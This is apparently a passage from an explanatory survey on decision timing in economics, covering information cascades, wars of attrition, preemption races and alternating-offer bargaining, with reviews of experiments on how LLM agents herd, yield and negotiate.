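When investment collapses in this way, players with good news ignore it because of what others did. A run of players who ignore their own information and copy those before them is called an information cascade. The first models of cascades, published in 1992 by Abhijit Banerjee and by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, had players move in a fixed order.

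Suppose players take turns saying whether a project is good or bad. Each has a signal that is right 70% of the time and hears the earlier answers, but not the signals behind them. If the first two say "good", a third player with a bad signal should reason that it cancels one of theirs, which leaves one good signal and a 70% chance that the project is good. She therefore says "good", as she would have with a good signal. The fourth player learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice, so he says "good" too, as does everyone after him.

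If players follow their own signal whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, about 16% of cascades settle on the wrong answer, however many players are in line. A cascade is based on the signals of very few players, so one public announcement about as reliable as a single player's signal can end it.

When players can choose when to move, the group may or may not learn the truth. Hauser, Murto and Välimäki (2023), in *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing*, find two equilibria in the same game. In one, a player with the strongest kind of signal decides first and everyone else immediately copies, so the group decides quickly and is often wrong. In the other, players decide gradually and the group eventually learns the truth, possibly after a long delay. The group can't be both fast and accurate, because if players expected others' decisions to reveal a lot very soon, they would all wait and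 nobody would reveal anything.

Waiting has drawbacks too. In the model in Murto and Välimäki's *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information* (2013), a large group's beliefs converge to the truth, but too late for the players to benefit fully. They do better than if they couldn't observe each other and worse than if they had known everything at the start. Learning also depends on who can see whom. *Network and timing effects in social learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Pan and Tamuz, 2024) shows that patient players arranged in a line fail to converge on the best action, while players in certain branching networks succeed.

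### Similar decisions without copying

A cluster of similar decisions can form without a cascade. In *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, Gul and Lundholm (1995) describe players whose choices cluster even though nobody ignores any information.

In a simple version, Ann and Ben each know a private number, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each wants to forecast the sum of the two. The penalty for delay grows with the sum, so a player with a high number has more reason to hurry. Suppose Ann has 0.6 and Ben has 0.4. If they had to forecast at the same moment, each would add 0.5, the average value of the other's number, so Ann would say 1.1 and Ben 0.9.

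If they can choose when to forecast, Ann goes first because her number is higher. By the time she acts, she knows that Ben's number is below 0.6, or he would have acted already. Her best guess for it is now 0.3, so she forecasts 0.9. Ben works out her number from this and forecasts exactly 1.0. The two forecasts are closer together than before, and both are at least as accurate.

Two features of this game prevent a cascade. A forecast can take any value, so it reveals exactly what the forecaster knew, whereas a yes-or-no investment decision reveals little of it. The player with the most extreme information also goes first, so the others learn the most important facts early.

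### Who goes first when some know more

Players with better signals seem the natural ones to lead, since they have the least to learn from the rest. The survey describes a 1997 model by Jianbo Zhang that works this way. Nobody knows how good anyone else's signal is, but the better a player's signal, the less time they are willing to wait. After a delay, the best-informed player acts and all the others copy at once. They are right to copy, because nobody has a signal strong enough to outweigh the leader's. But the whole group then relies on a single signal, which may be wrong.

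*Who goes first?* (Wagner, 2018) reaches a different result by assuming instead that the first player to invest reveals whether the project works, so the others can follow a success and avoid a failure. Wagner's example is Werner Forssmann, a German physician who in 1929 threaded a tube through a vein into his own heart. Others had developed the method on animals decades earlier, but doctors widely believed it would kill a person, so progress depended on someone being willing to test it on a human.

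Even a well-informed player can learn a lot from the outcome of a less-informed player's choice, though little from the choice itself. Being well informed is therefore no longer a reason to move first. If the players are about equally well informed, they all wait, grow more pessimistic as nobody acts, and invest too little overall.

If one player is much better informed than the other, the less-informed player may move first. Suppose Ann has a good test of the project and Ben has a crude one. If Ann's result were very favourable, she would be keen to invest and would wait only if Ben seemed likely to invest soon. For both to wait, Ben must therefore be more likely than Ann to invest at any given moment. But the more likely he is to invest, the more Ann learns about his signal from each moment he waits. This leaves him with even less private information, so he must become more likely still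 to invest.

In the long run, Ben is certain to invest if Ann has not, while Ann becomes less and less likely to invest, even though she still expects a profit. Wagner describes this as the poorly informed (Ben) driving out the well informed (Ann). It can produce too much investment, and the poorly informed bear most of the cost. If LLM agents can see how each other's attempts turn out, the agent that tries something first may not be the one with the best reason to think it will work.

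### How people time their decisions

People do wait to learn from others' choices. In *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, Çelen and Hyndman gave pairs of participants three stages to choose between a safe option and a risky one that they could not undo. Participants delayed, which let them see what the other had chosen.

In an experiment that Ivanov, Levin and Peck published in 2008, only one group of participants weighed the value of waiting the way the theory assumes. A second group ignored what others did, and a third took whatever action looked best at the time, without considering what they might learn later.

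In *Herding and Contrarianism in a Financial Trading Experiment with Endogenous Timing*, Park and Sgroi (2008) studied timing in a market where the price moves after every trade. This makes waiting less attractive, because the price already reflects much of what a trader learns from others. They recorded over 2,000 trades in a security with three possible values. Each participant received a signal that was clearly good, clearly bad or ambiguous, and chose when to trade and whether to buy or sell.

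Participants with clearly good or bad signals traded first, as Gul and Lundholm's model suggests. Among those with ambiguous signals, the last to trade were those whose signal pointed to either a very good or a very bad outcome, like news of a takeover that could greatly benefit or ruin a company. In theory, these traders are the most likely to herd, which here means planning to sell at the start but buying after the price has risen, or planning to buy but selling after it has fallen. Such a signal raised the probability of herding by about 30%, compared with only about 6% in Park and Sgroi's companion experiment, where the trading order was fixed.

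Fixed-order experiments may understate herding because they force hesitant traders to act before they have seen much. Even so, participants herded less often than the theory predicted. About half of all trades came within 1.5 seconds of another, but this happened regardless of the traders' signals, so it is not good evidence that they were acting on what they had learned.

People also tend to give their own information too much weight. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a meta-study by Georg Weizsäcker, who found that participants in fixed-order experiments followed their own signals more often than was best for them.

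### Do LLM agents learn from earlier choices?

Waiting helps an agent only if it will use what it sees. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) tested this by putting LLM agents through an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, all much weaker than the best models of December 2026.

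The agents traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each agent saw the earlier trades and said what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one. Signals were right 70% of the time. In the first version, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so an agent always did best to follow its own signal. In the second, the price adjusted too slowly because the market maker who set it did not know whether there was any news to trade on, so an agent could sometimes profit by ignoring its signal and following the others.

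| | People | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Price adjusts fully: followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Price adjusts fully: made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Price adjusts slowly: followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Price adjusts slowly: made the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", and conclude that LLM agents may herd less than people and so cause fewer price bubbles. The label is misleading for the second market, where herding was the more profitable choice in 37% of the agents' decisions but the agents never herded. People also rarely herded.

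In one case, after four purchases and one sale had brought the price to 62, Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30 and chose to sell. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth about 83 even with a bad signal, so Claude should have bought. When Hansen and Lee held the price fixed, as in the simple cascade described above, the agents followed their own signals more than 99% of the time.

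The agents did better when the prompt told them when herding was the best choice. Their average profit in the second market rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency, although they still missed many opportunities. This suggests that they had failed to work out what the earlier trades meant, rather than simply being unwilling to follow others.

The models also differed widely from one another. In the first market, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71%, but Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so in fewer than 40%, less often than people. In most of their other decisions, these two models followed one signal and declined to trade on the other. Wording also mattered. When a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time.

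*Steering the Herd* (2025) also found that LLM agents were slow to join a cascade. They gave too much weight to signals that contradicted their prior beliefs, so they needed stronger evidence from others before they ignored their own.

More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Music Lab, a well-known study in which people chose among unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent picked four of 48 songs by title, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had.

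Seeing how many others had chosen each song changed which songs became popular far more among LLM agents than it had among people. The effect was about nine times as large when the songs were in random order and four times as large when the most popular came first. With the most popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did, in all 13 models. The better songs tended to recover over time in 15 of 16 groups of people, but showed no consistent recovery among LLM agents. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison with people is rough, because they listened to the songs while the agents only read the lyrics.

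The two studies may differ because their agents had different information. Hansen and Lee's agents had a signal with a stated accuracy, so they could calculate a value without looking at anyone else. The song agents had no such number and no right answer, and they had to choose four songs from a long list of titles, so the counts were an easy guide.

How an experiment presents other agents' choices can also affect the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an earlier study that had told a model how many others chose each answer. Advanced models recognised the classic experiment the study was based on. The herding shrank or vanished when agents learned each other's views through discussion instead. Hashemi and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their counts came from earlier agents' real choices, but models may also recognise the Music Lab experiment.

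None of these experiments on LLM agents tested the choice to wait. In Hansen and Lee's market, the software picked one trader at random each period, and an agent that declined to trade could not trade later. The agents in the song experiment acted in a fixed order.

The results still matter to anyone playing against such agents. In the two-signal game, an agent that ignores what others do has no reason to wait, because waiting would reduce its payoff from 0.10 to 0.09. If Ben were such an agent and always acted at once on a good signal, Ann could earn 0.128 by waiting every time.

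## When does waiting become a standoff, and when a race?

In the investment models of the last section, a player who moved first gave the others information but took nothing away from them. Often, though, the first move also settles who gets what. In what economists call a war of attrition, Ann and Ben each want the other to back down, so both wait, and the delay leaves them worse off. In a preemption game, each wants to get in before the other, so they may both plan to move too early.

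### The war of attrition

Suppose Ann and Ben both claim a prize worth 100 to each of them. Each loses 2 for every minute the dispute lasts. When one gives up, the other takes the prize, and neither recovers those losses.

If Ben knew that Ann would quit after exactly ten minutes, he would stay slightly longer than that. Ann would then do better to quit at once and save 20. So if both use the same strategy, they must randomise. Let λ be the rate at which Ann gives up, so that her chance of quitting in any short interval is λ times its length. Waiting a little longer costs Ben 2 a minute and brings him the prize at a rate of 100λ a minute. He is willing to randomise only if the two are equal:

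100λ = 2, which gives λ = 0.02.

In general, each player gives up at a rate equal to the other's waiting cost divided by the other's prize.

If each player gives up at a rate of 0.02 a minute, each plans to hold out for 50 minutes on average. The dispute ends when either gives up, so the two rates add up to 0.04, and the first player gives up after 25 minutes on average. Each player wins half the time, which is worth 50 on average, and uses up 50 on average by waiting, so the expected gain is zero.

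About 14% of these disputes last more than 50 minutes, by which time each player has spent more than the prize is worth. Staying in is still not a mistake, because the money already spent can't be recovered and the expected gain from waiting another minute still equals the cost, as it did in the first minute.

In another equilibrium, Ann gives up at once because she expects that Ben never will. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) describes the full set of equilibria, in which one player may give up immediately with any probability from zero to one, and if the dispute continues, both then give up at the rates above. The model therefore gives very little basis for predicting who will win.

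In the randomised equilibrium, oddly, a player who loses very little by waiting, as a software agent often does, usually gives up before an opponent who loses much more. Suppose Ben's cost falls to 0.2 a minute while Ann's stays at 2. Ann's rate of giving up has to keep Ben indifferent between waiting and giving up, so it falls to 0.002 a minute, and she now plans to hold out for 500 minutes on average. Ben's rate depends on Ann's cost, so it stays at 0.02, and he gives up first ten times out of eleven.

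If Ann gave up any faster than this, Ben would always prefer to wait, so she would do best to leave immediately. That is also an equilibrium, and a more natural one. The formula gives the rates that would keep both players willing to go on, but not how they would reach those rates.

### A small chance that someone never yields

Abreu and Gul resolve this ambiguity by making each player slightly unsure about the other. In their model, two players divide a sum of money, and each has a small probability of being an obstinate type who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. An ordinary player can imitate an obstinate one by making the same demand and sticking to it.

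Suppose Ann and Ben each have a 1% chance of being obstinate, meaning they will never give up, and both have the original cost of 2 a minute. Only ordinary players quit, so the longer Ben stays, the more likely he is to be obstinate. That probability rises from 1% to 10% after 115 minutes and reaches 100% after about 230. The same is true of Ann.

Both players must reach 100% at the same moment. If Ben got there first, an ordinary Ann would give up at that moment. An ordinary Ben would foresee this and would not quit in the minutes just before. Ann would then have no reason to wait through those minutes, because she was waiting only for the chance that he might quit. Only one equilibrium meets this requirement.

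Suppose Ben's cost is 0.2 again. Because Ann gives up so slowly, 230 minutes of waiting would raise the probability that she is obstinate only from 1% to 1.6%, while Ben's would reach 100%. Both probabilities can reach 100% at the same time only if Ann is very likely to give up at the start, so that staying in is already strong evidence that she is obstinate. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006), a set of lecture notes on the model, gives a formula for the probability that Ann gives up at the start, which is about 98% here. Ben now expects to gain about 98, and an ordinary Ann expects nothing. A 1% doubt on each side is enough to reverse the odd result and favour the player with the lower cost of waiting.

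Reputation can have the same effect as patience. If both costs are 2, but Ben has a 2% chance of being obstinate and Ann has a 1% chance, Ann gives up at once half the time.

In Abreu and Gul's own model, waiting hurts players only because they value money less the later it arrives. A player who waits delays the share they could accept now in the hope of getting the extra share they would receive if the other gave in. A player is stronger if they are more patient or more likely to be obstinate, and weaker if they demand more, because a large demand leaves the other side little to gain by accepting and so less to lose from delay.

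As the chance that a bargainer is obstinate shrinks towards zero, delay disappears, and with many possible demands the shares depend only on the bargainers' patience. If Ann discounts the future twice as fast as Ben, he gets two-thirds. The order and timing of offers hardly matter as long as both sides can make them often, whereas they can be crucial in standard models of alternating-offer bargaining.

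Some evidence from human players supports the mechanism. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the model in a laboratory, with obstinate players added. Participants imitated the obstinate players, as the theory predicts. But according to *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026), they also made more aggressive demands and stayed in conflict longer than the theory predicts.

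Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser find that a tough reputation can hurt a player who is in two public disputes at once. If she gives in to one opponent, the other sees that she is flexible, so she must give in to both. Suppose the disputes have equal stakes, and the chance of being obstinate is 4% for her strong opponent, 2% for her and 1% for her weak opponent. If the disputes were separate and private, the weak opponent would give in to her at once half the time, but she loses that advantage in public, where nobody gives in at the start. A company that uses the same LLM agent in many visible negotiations might face a similar problem, because a concession in one would be evidence about how the agent behaves in the others.

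### The race to move first

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied the opposite problem, in which two firms can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. Each firm wants to wait for a lower price, but also to adopt before the other.

In a simplified example, Ann and Ben will sell competing products for 20 months, and each can buy a new machine once. The machine's price is half the square of the months remaining, so it falls from 200 today to 50 in month 10 and 12.5 in month 15. If neither has the machine, each earns 6 a month. If only one has it, the owner earns 16 and the other earns 4. If both have it, each earns 9.

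Once one player has bought the machine, the other does best to wait until month 15. Until then, the price falls by more than 5 a month, which is what the machine would add to the follower's profit. The total profits therefore depend on when the leader buys:

| Leader buys in month | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 92.5 |
| 1 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 122.5 | 102.5 |
| 10 | 135 | 112.5 |

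Ann would most like to lead in month 10 and earn 135. But if Ben expects this, he can buy just before her and earn almost 135 instead of 112.5. Ann can then plan to buy slightly earlier still, and so on. This stops at month 1, when the leader and the follower both earn 94.5. Any earlier, each would rather follow. In equilibrium, one of them buys in month 1 and the other in month 15, and each is equally likely to go first. Economists call this rent equalisation, because the threat of being overtaken removes the whole advantage of leading.

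The race hurts the follower as well. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum in which firms fix their adoption dates in advance and can't react to each other. Under those rules, one firm in this example would buy in month 10 and earn 135, and the other would buy in month 15 and earn 112.5. Both earn less in the race because neither can promise not to jump ahead.

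Fudenberg and Tirole also found limits to this result. With more than two firms, the threat of preemption does not generally equalise payoffs, and if leading offers only a small gain, the firms may manage to wait. Suppose a sole owner earned 12 a month instead of 16. The most a leader could then earn is 123, while each player would earn 124.5 if both waited and bought together in month 17. Neither would gain by buying earlier, so buying together would be an equilibrium.

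Players in a race also risk moving at once. If Ann and Ben both bought in month 1, each would lose 3.5 in total. Thijssen (2012), in *Equilibria in Continuous Time Preemption Games with Spectrally-Negative Markovian Payoffs*, shows that players race only if they have time to sort out which of them goes first. Without that time, the risk of moving at once deters them, and one of them moves when an assigned leader would have moved. So agents that act too fast to see each other's moves won't necessarily race harder.

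There is some evidence of preemption in real markets. Hoppe cites David Genesove's study of US daily newspapers deciding whether to adopt offset printing presses in the 1960s. Where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press, as you would expect if papers adopted partly to get ahead of a rival.

### What turns one into the other

*Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) shows that a standoff and a race can both arise in the same game. Two firms share a market in which competition leaves them no profit. Either can pay to move to a new market, which would give each firm a market to itself. If the new market, after the cost of moving, is worth more than having the old one alone, both firms race to move. If it is worth less than that but still worth entering, each wants the other to move, and both miss out on profit until one does. If the new market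 isn't yet worth entering, waiting costs nothing and neither firm moves.

During the standoff, each firm yields at a rate equal to the cost of waiting divided by the gain from following instead of leading, as in the earlier formula. But the value of each market drifts randomly, so a standoff can turn into a race before either firm yields.

Doubt about whether a technology works can turn a race to adopt it into a standoff. Hoppe-Wewetzer (2000), in *Second-mover advantages in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty*, showed this for two firms that both learn whether the technology works as soon as one of them adopts it. If success is likely enough, the firms race. Below a certain probability of success, each firm prefers the other to go first, because the chance to avoid a failure is worth more than a head start.

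When the probability of success falls below that point, both firms' expected payoffs jump. Suppose Ann and Ben's machine has only a 50% chance of raising profits and otherwise does nothing. Following is then better than leading at every date. The best time to lead is halfway through month 19, when the machine is very cheap. The leader then expects to earn 121.1 and the follower 121.7. Both do better than the 94.5 they would earn if the machine were certain to work, because they no longer waste money racing for it.

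The cost of preparing also affects whether agents race or wait. In Hoppe's work with Ulrich Lehmann-Grube, firms decide when to launch a product whose quality improves over time. If the improvement costs nothing, the firms always race to launch first. If they must pay heavily for research until they launch, following becomes more profitable, so they wait.

Stańczak and Struski study a "reverse war of attrition", which reverses the usual effects of waiting and of outlasting the other player. Waiting brings in money, but the last player to move incurs a penalty. Their main example is two shops that still have stock bought before a rise in wholesale prices. Each profits by selling at the old price, but if one raises its prices first, the other gets a rush of customers and may run out of stock.

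Suppose each shop earns 10 a day at the old price, the last to change loses 100, and both must change within 30 days. The shops fix their dates in advance and keep them secret. In the symmetric equilibrium, neither changes its price in the first 20 days, and each picks a random moment in the last ten. Waiting one more day then earns 10 and adds a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, so the expected gain and loss are equal. If a shop earned 20 a day while it was the only one still at the old, cheaper price, both would choose from about the last seven days instead.

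This pattern looks like a standoff for most of the month and then like a scramble, although the payoffs haven't changed. A long delay followed by a rush is therefore weak evidence of a new advantage from moving first. The result depends on the shops sticking to their dates. If they could change plans for free, a shop whose rival had already moved might prefer to keep selling at the old price, since it would owe the penalty either way.

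### LLM agents in a war of attrition

In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025), pairs of LLM agents played a war of attrition in rounds. The agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model far weaker than the best models of December 2026. The prize was worth 5. Continuing cost 2 in the first round, and the cost halved each round after that, so an agent's total cost always stayed below the prize. If neither agent had surrendered by round 30, the software made both surrender and neither won. The agents could exchange messages, and the researchers told them to aim for an equilibrium.

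Even without extra training, the agents tended to end the game early. But both surrendered together in a notable share of games, especially near the end. After Huh and Mohapatra trained the model further, joint surrenders fell to zero, and one agent gave up while the other won. The pattern was similar in a version where costs varied at random, but those games lasted longer.

Training seems to have taught the agents to settle who yields, which is different from moving closer to the randomised equilibrium. In that equilibrium, players become less likely to give up each round because the cost halves. Both would hold out until the forced ending in roughly a quarter to a half of games, depending on whether they could quit before paying the first 2. Some of the late joint surrenders are therefore expected in theory. Others happened because the software treated any badly formatted reply as a decision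 to continue.

The trained agents instead behaved more like players in the equilibria where one yields and the other doesn't. They had a lot of help, since the training rewarded them for reaching the chosen solution, both agents were copies of the same model, and they could talk to each other. Agents from separate training runs also coordinated in the study's simpler, one-shot games, but Huh and Mohapatra did not run that test on the war of attrition.

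The study also included the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to swerve and the worst outcome is that neither does. The agents sent sensible messages, but even after several rounds of discussion they struggled to get exactly one of them to swerve. They managed this reliably only after the researchers trained the players as well as another LLM that could add rules to the game.

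Huh and Mohapatra report how the games ended but do not compare the agents' quitting times with the rates the theory predicts. The two agents also valued the prize equally in the basic version and lost the same amount by waiting. The results therefore do not show whether an LLM agent facing an opponent that loses almost nothing by waiting would give in at once, as it should if that opponent might never yield, or hold out longer, as the simple formula implies.

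## Who should open a negotiation, and how long do agents hold out?

The order of offers matters in the standard bargaining model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, but how much each side loses from delay usually matters much more. In Abreu and Gul's model, the order hardly matters.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Ann and Ben have 100 to divide. Ann proposes a split. If Ben accepts, the game ends, and if he refuses, he proposes a split in the next round. They take turns until one of them accepts. Both value money less the later they receive it. A player's discount factor is what 1 received next round is worth to them now, so it is close to 1 for a patient player and lower for an impatient one. Suppose Ann and Ben both have a discount factor of 0.9, and both know it.

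Ben accepts any offer that is worth at least as much to him as refusing. If he refuses, he becomes the proposer, so he gets a proposer's share, but one round late. Call that share x. Ann must therefore offer him 0.9x, and she keeps the rest:

x = 1 − 0.9x, which gives x ≈ 0.53.

Ann asks for about 53, and Ben accepts 47 at once. Ben might threaten to refuse anything below 60, but that threat is no more credible than his threat to go to the boxing alone, because once Ann has offered him 47, he can't do better by refusing.

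If their discount factors differ, Ann's share when she opens is

(1 − Ben's factor) ÷ (1 − Ann's factor × Ben's factor).

| Ann's factor | Ben's factor | Ann's share if she opens | Ann's share if Ben opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3% | 49.7% |

When Ben's factor is 0.99 and Ann's is 0.9, each refusal reduces the value of a deal by 10% for Ann but only 1% for Ben. Ann therefore gets only about 9% of the total, even though she opens. She would do better being as patient as Ben than going first.

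In every row, Ann's share when Ben opens is her share when she opens multiplied by her own discount factor. Letting him open reduces her payoff by as much as starting the whole negotiation one round late. She therefore always prefers to open, but gains little from it if she is patient. Two LLM agents that exchange offers every few seconds lose almost no time in a round, so equally patient agents should split the money about evenly whoever opens, unless something else makes each round reduce the value of a deal.

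Nobody in this model waits, because the first offer is always good enough to accept. This result depends on Ann and Ben knowing each other's preferences. If Ann didn't know how much Ben would pay for an item, she might start with a high price and lower it, and he might turn down a good price to seem less keen. Economists therefore look to private information to explain why real bargainers take so long.

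### What people gain by opening

Psychologists give a different reason for going first. An opening offer can act as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it. Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler reported in 2001 that negotiators who made the first offer tended to get the better deal, and that the first offer predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the recipient focused on the opener's alternatives or on their own target.

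Later experiments found situations in which opening hurts. Maaravi and Levy (2017) studied negotiations in which one side knew the market and the other didn't, and found that both sides did better by not going first. An uninformed negotiator can learn what an item is worth from an informed opponent's offer, but may name far too generous a price when opening blindly. Loschelder and colleagues (2014) studied first offers that revealed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. The recipient could then pretend to give way on that issue and demand something in return.

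A high first offer works best when it reveals little about the person making it and the recipient has little other information. Rubinstein's first-mover advantage, by contrast, comes only from what the parties lose by delaying and doesn't depend on errors of judgement.

In a study of more than 25 million negotiations between people on eBay, more patient buyers got lower prices, which supports the theory's emphasis on patience. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites this study. It also describes programs that Green and Plunkett trained on eBay data in 2022, before the current generation of LLM agents. Those programs did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining longer.

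### Does it matter which LLM agent goes first?

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had agents bargain over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit and the buyer resells it for 60. They must agree on how many units the buyer takes and how much it pays in total. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Each agent's prompt includes both sides' discount factors but doesn't explain what to offer.

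In the main experiment, nine models negotiated with copies of themselves, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, so even the strongest were well behind the best models of December 2026.

In theory, a buyer that opens makes an offer that reveals its demand, and the seller accepts. A seller that opens makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer settles in the second round with a counteroffer. The agents took much longer:

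| | Predicted rounds | Actual rounds | Buyer's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer opens | 1.00 | 2.97 | 54.1% |
| Seller opens | 1.50 | 2.99 | 52.8% |
| Average | 1.25 | 2.98 | 53.5% |

The buyer gained only 1.3 percentage points by opening. Under Rubinstein's formula, the gain would have averaged about 8 points across the experiment's four pairs of discount factors if both sides had known the demand.

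Patience made much more difference. Buyers got 70.9% of the gains when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but only 40.2% when these were swapped. The theory predicts about 91% and 13%. The more patient side got the larger share, as predicted, but the splits were much closer to even.

Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience and none to who opened, but the four factors they compared explain only about 15% of all the variation. The company that made the model, which was not one of those factors, also mattered. Buyers averaged 40% with OpenAI's models on both sides, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

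Sellers' opening offers can't be the main explanation for the extra rounds, because negotiations took just as long when the buyer opened. The study attributes the extra rounds to those offers, which averaged about 60 units, midway between high and low demand, and so didn't separate the two kinds of buyer. But buyers who opened asked for an average of 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, so the seller could usually tell which kind it faced after one offer, and the bargaining continued anyway. Chatting wasn't the cause either, since agents that could exchange only numbers took slightly longer, at 3.15 rounds.

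The finding in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* that buyers paid less when they opened is weaker evidence than it first appears. It comes from the study's benchmark, AgoraBench, and rests on three old Gemini models bargaining over a camera. These are the average prices they paid, in dollars:

| Buyer | Seller opens at 550 | Seller opens at 520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
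| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 444.6 | 432.1 | 422.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 470.2 | 455.4 | 434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 481.4 | 476.0 | 485.6 |

Two of the three buyers paid less for the camera when they made the first offer, and the third paid more. The seller's opening price had a more consistent effect. All three buyers paid 5 to 15 dollars more when the seller started 30 dollars higher. The higher opening price may have anchored the buyers by raising what they thought the camera was worth, but the same result could occur if the seller made its usual concessions from a higher starting point.

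### Opening high and coming down

Bergemann and colleagues measured how agents opened and conceded in 15,000 negotiations between five models: o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each side had a private reservation price. In 400 of the 600 cases, the buyer's was higher than the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. The seller always posted the first price, and the two sides had up to ten rounds to agree.

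The table gives each model's average share of the available gains in the deals it closed, where a deal could benefit both:

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its reservation price on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55% of the remaining gap between its price and its reservation price in each round. This rate overstates how generous o3 was, because it started so high. With a reservation price of 100, it would open at 304 and come down to about 192 after one such concession, close to where the other sellers started.

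Despite its high opening offers, o3 closed 95.6% of these deals as a seller. It closed 98.0% as a buyer, and both rates were the highest for the role. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer, giving up 67% of its remaining room per round. It got the smallest share and still closed only 86.4% of deals.

With only five models, the study can't separate the effect of a high opening from everything else o3 did well. The prompts also recommended anchoring and making smaller concessions over time, so the agents did not discover these tactics themselves. But all five received the same advice and used it very differently.

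Bergemann and colleagues describe the sellers' larger share as a structural first-mover advantage, but the seller always went first, so the advantage could equally come from being the seller. The games in which each model played itself suggest that going first helped an agent little unless it exploited the position. The seller got 51.5% of the gains when DeepSeek-V3 played itself and 67.7% when o3 did.

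The results of a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, also depended on its opponent. As a buyer in Liang and Xu's experiment, it opened by asking for 82–92% of the gains and won an average of 66.7% against GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, but only 53.9% against itself. An extreme opening offer seems to help when the other side doesn't respond with an extreme offer of its own.

Aggressive proposals can earn an agent more even when the other side often rejects them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several LLMs and programs that used probability calculations to choose their offers. The programs earned the most, although other players frequently rejected their aggressive proposals. The LLMs traded more conservatively and earned about as much as people did.

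*Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (Newsroom America, 5 December 2026) describes a Yale analysis of bargaining between "five leading AI models", without naming the models or the study. The analysis is very probably the study by Bergemann and colleagues, because the numbers of negotiations and models match, and Bergemann and Ghili both work at Yale. If so, the "leading" models date from 2025, and the ranking is weak evidence about the strongest agents now.

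The same researchers also trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the models' share of each deal in most conditions. But when selling to GPT-4.1, the 14B model then closed only 49% of possible deals, down from 97%. Its average gain per negotiation fell from about 38% of what was available to 34% or less, even on the most favourable reading of the results. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 restored the deal rate but eliminated the increase in share. Agents can therefore learn to hold out for a better price, but they can also learn to hold out so much that the lost deals outweigh the better prices.

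### Agents that let the deadline pass

Real negotiations often have a deadline, unlike those in Rubinstein's model. People concede more as a deadline approaches, and they reach many of their agreements just before it. An agent can do the same only if it knows how much time is left.

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer, including the salary, signing bonus, vacation days and start date. Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds on a simulated clock. Every message used up the time a person would need to speak it at 150 words a minute, and the prompts explained this rule. Most of the results described here come from GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time.

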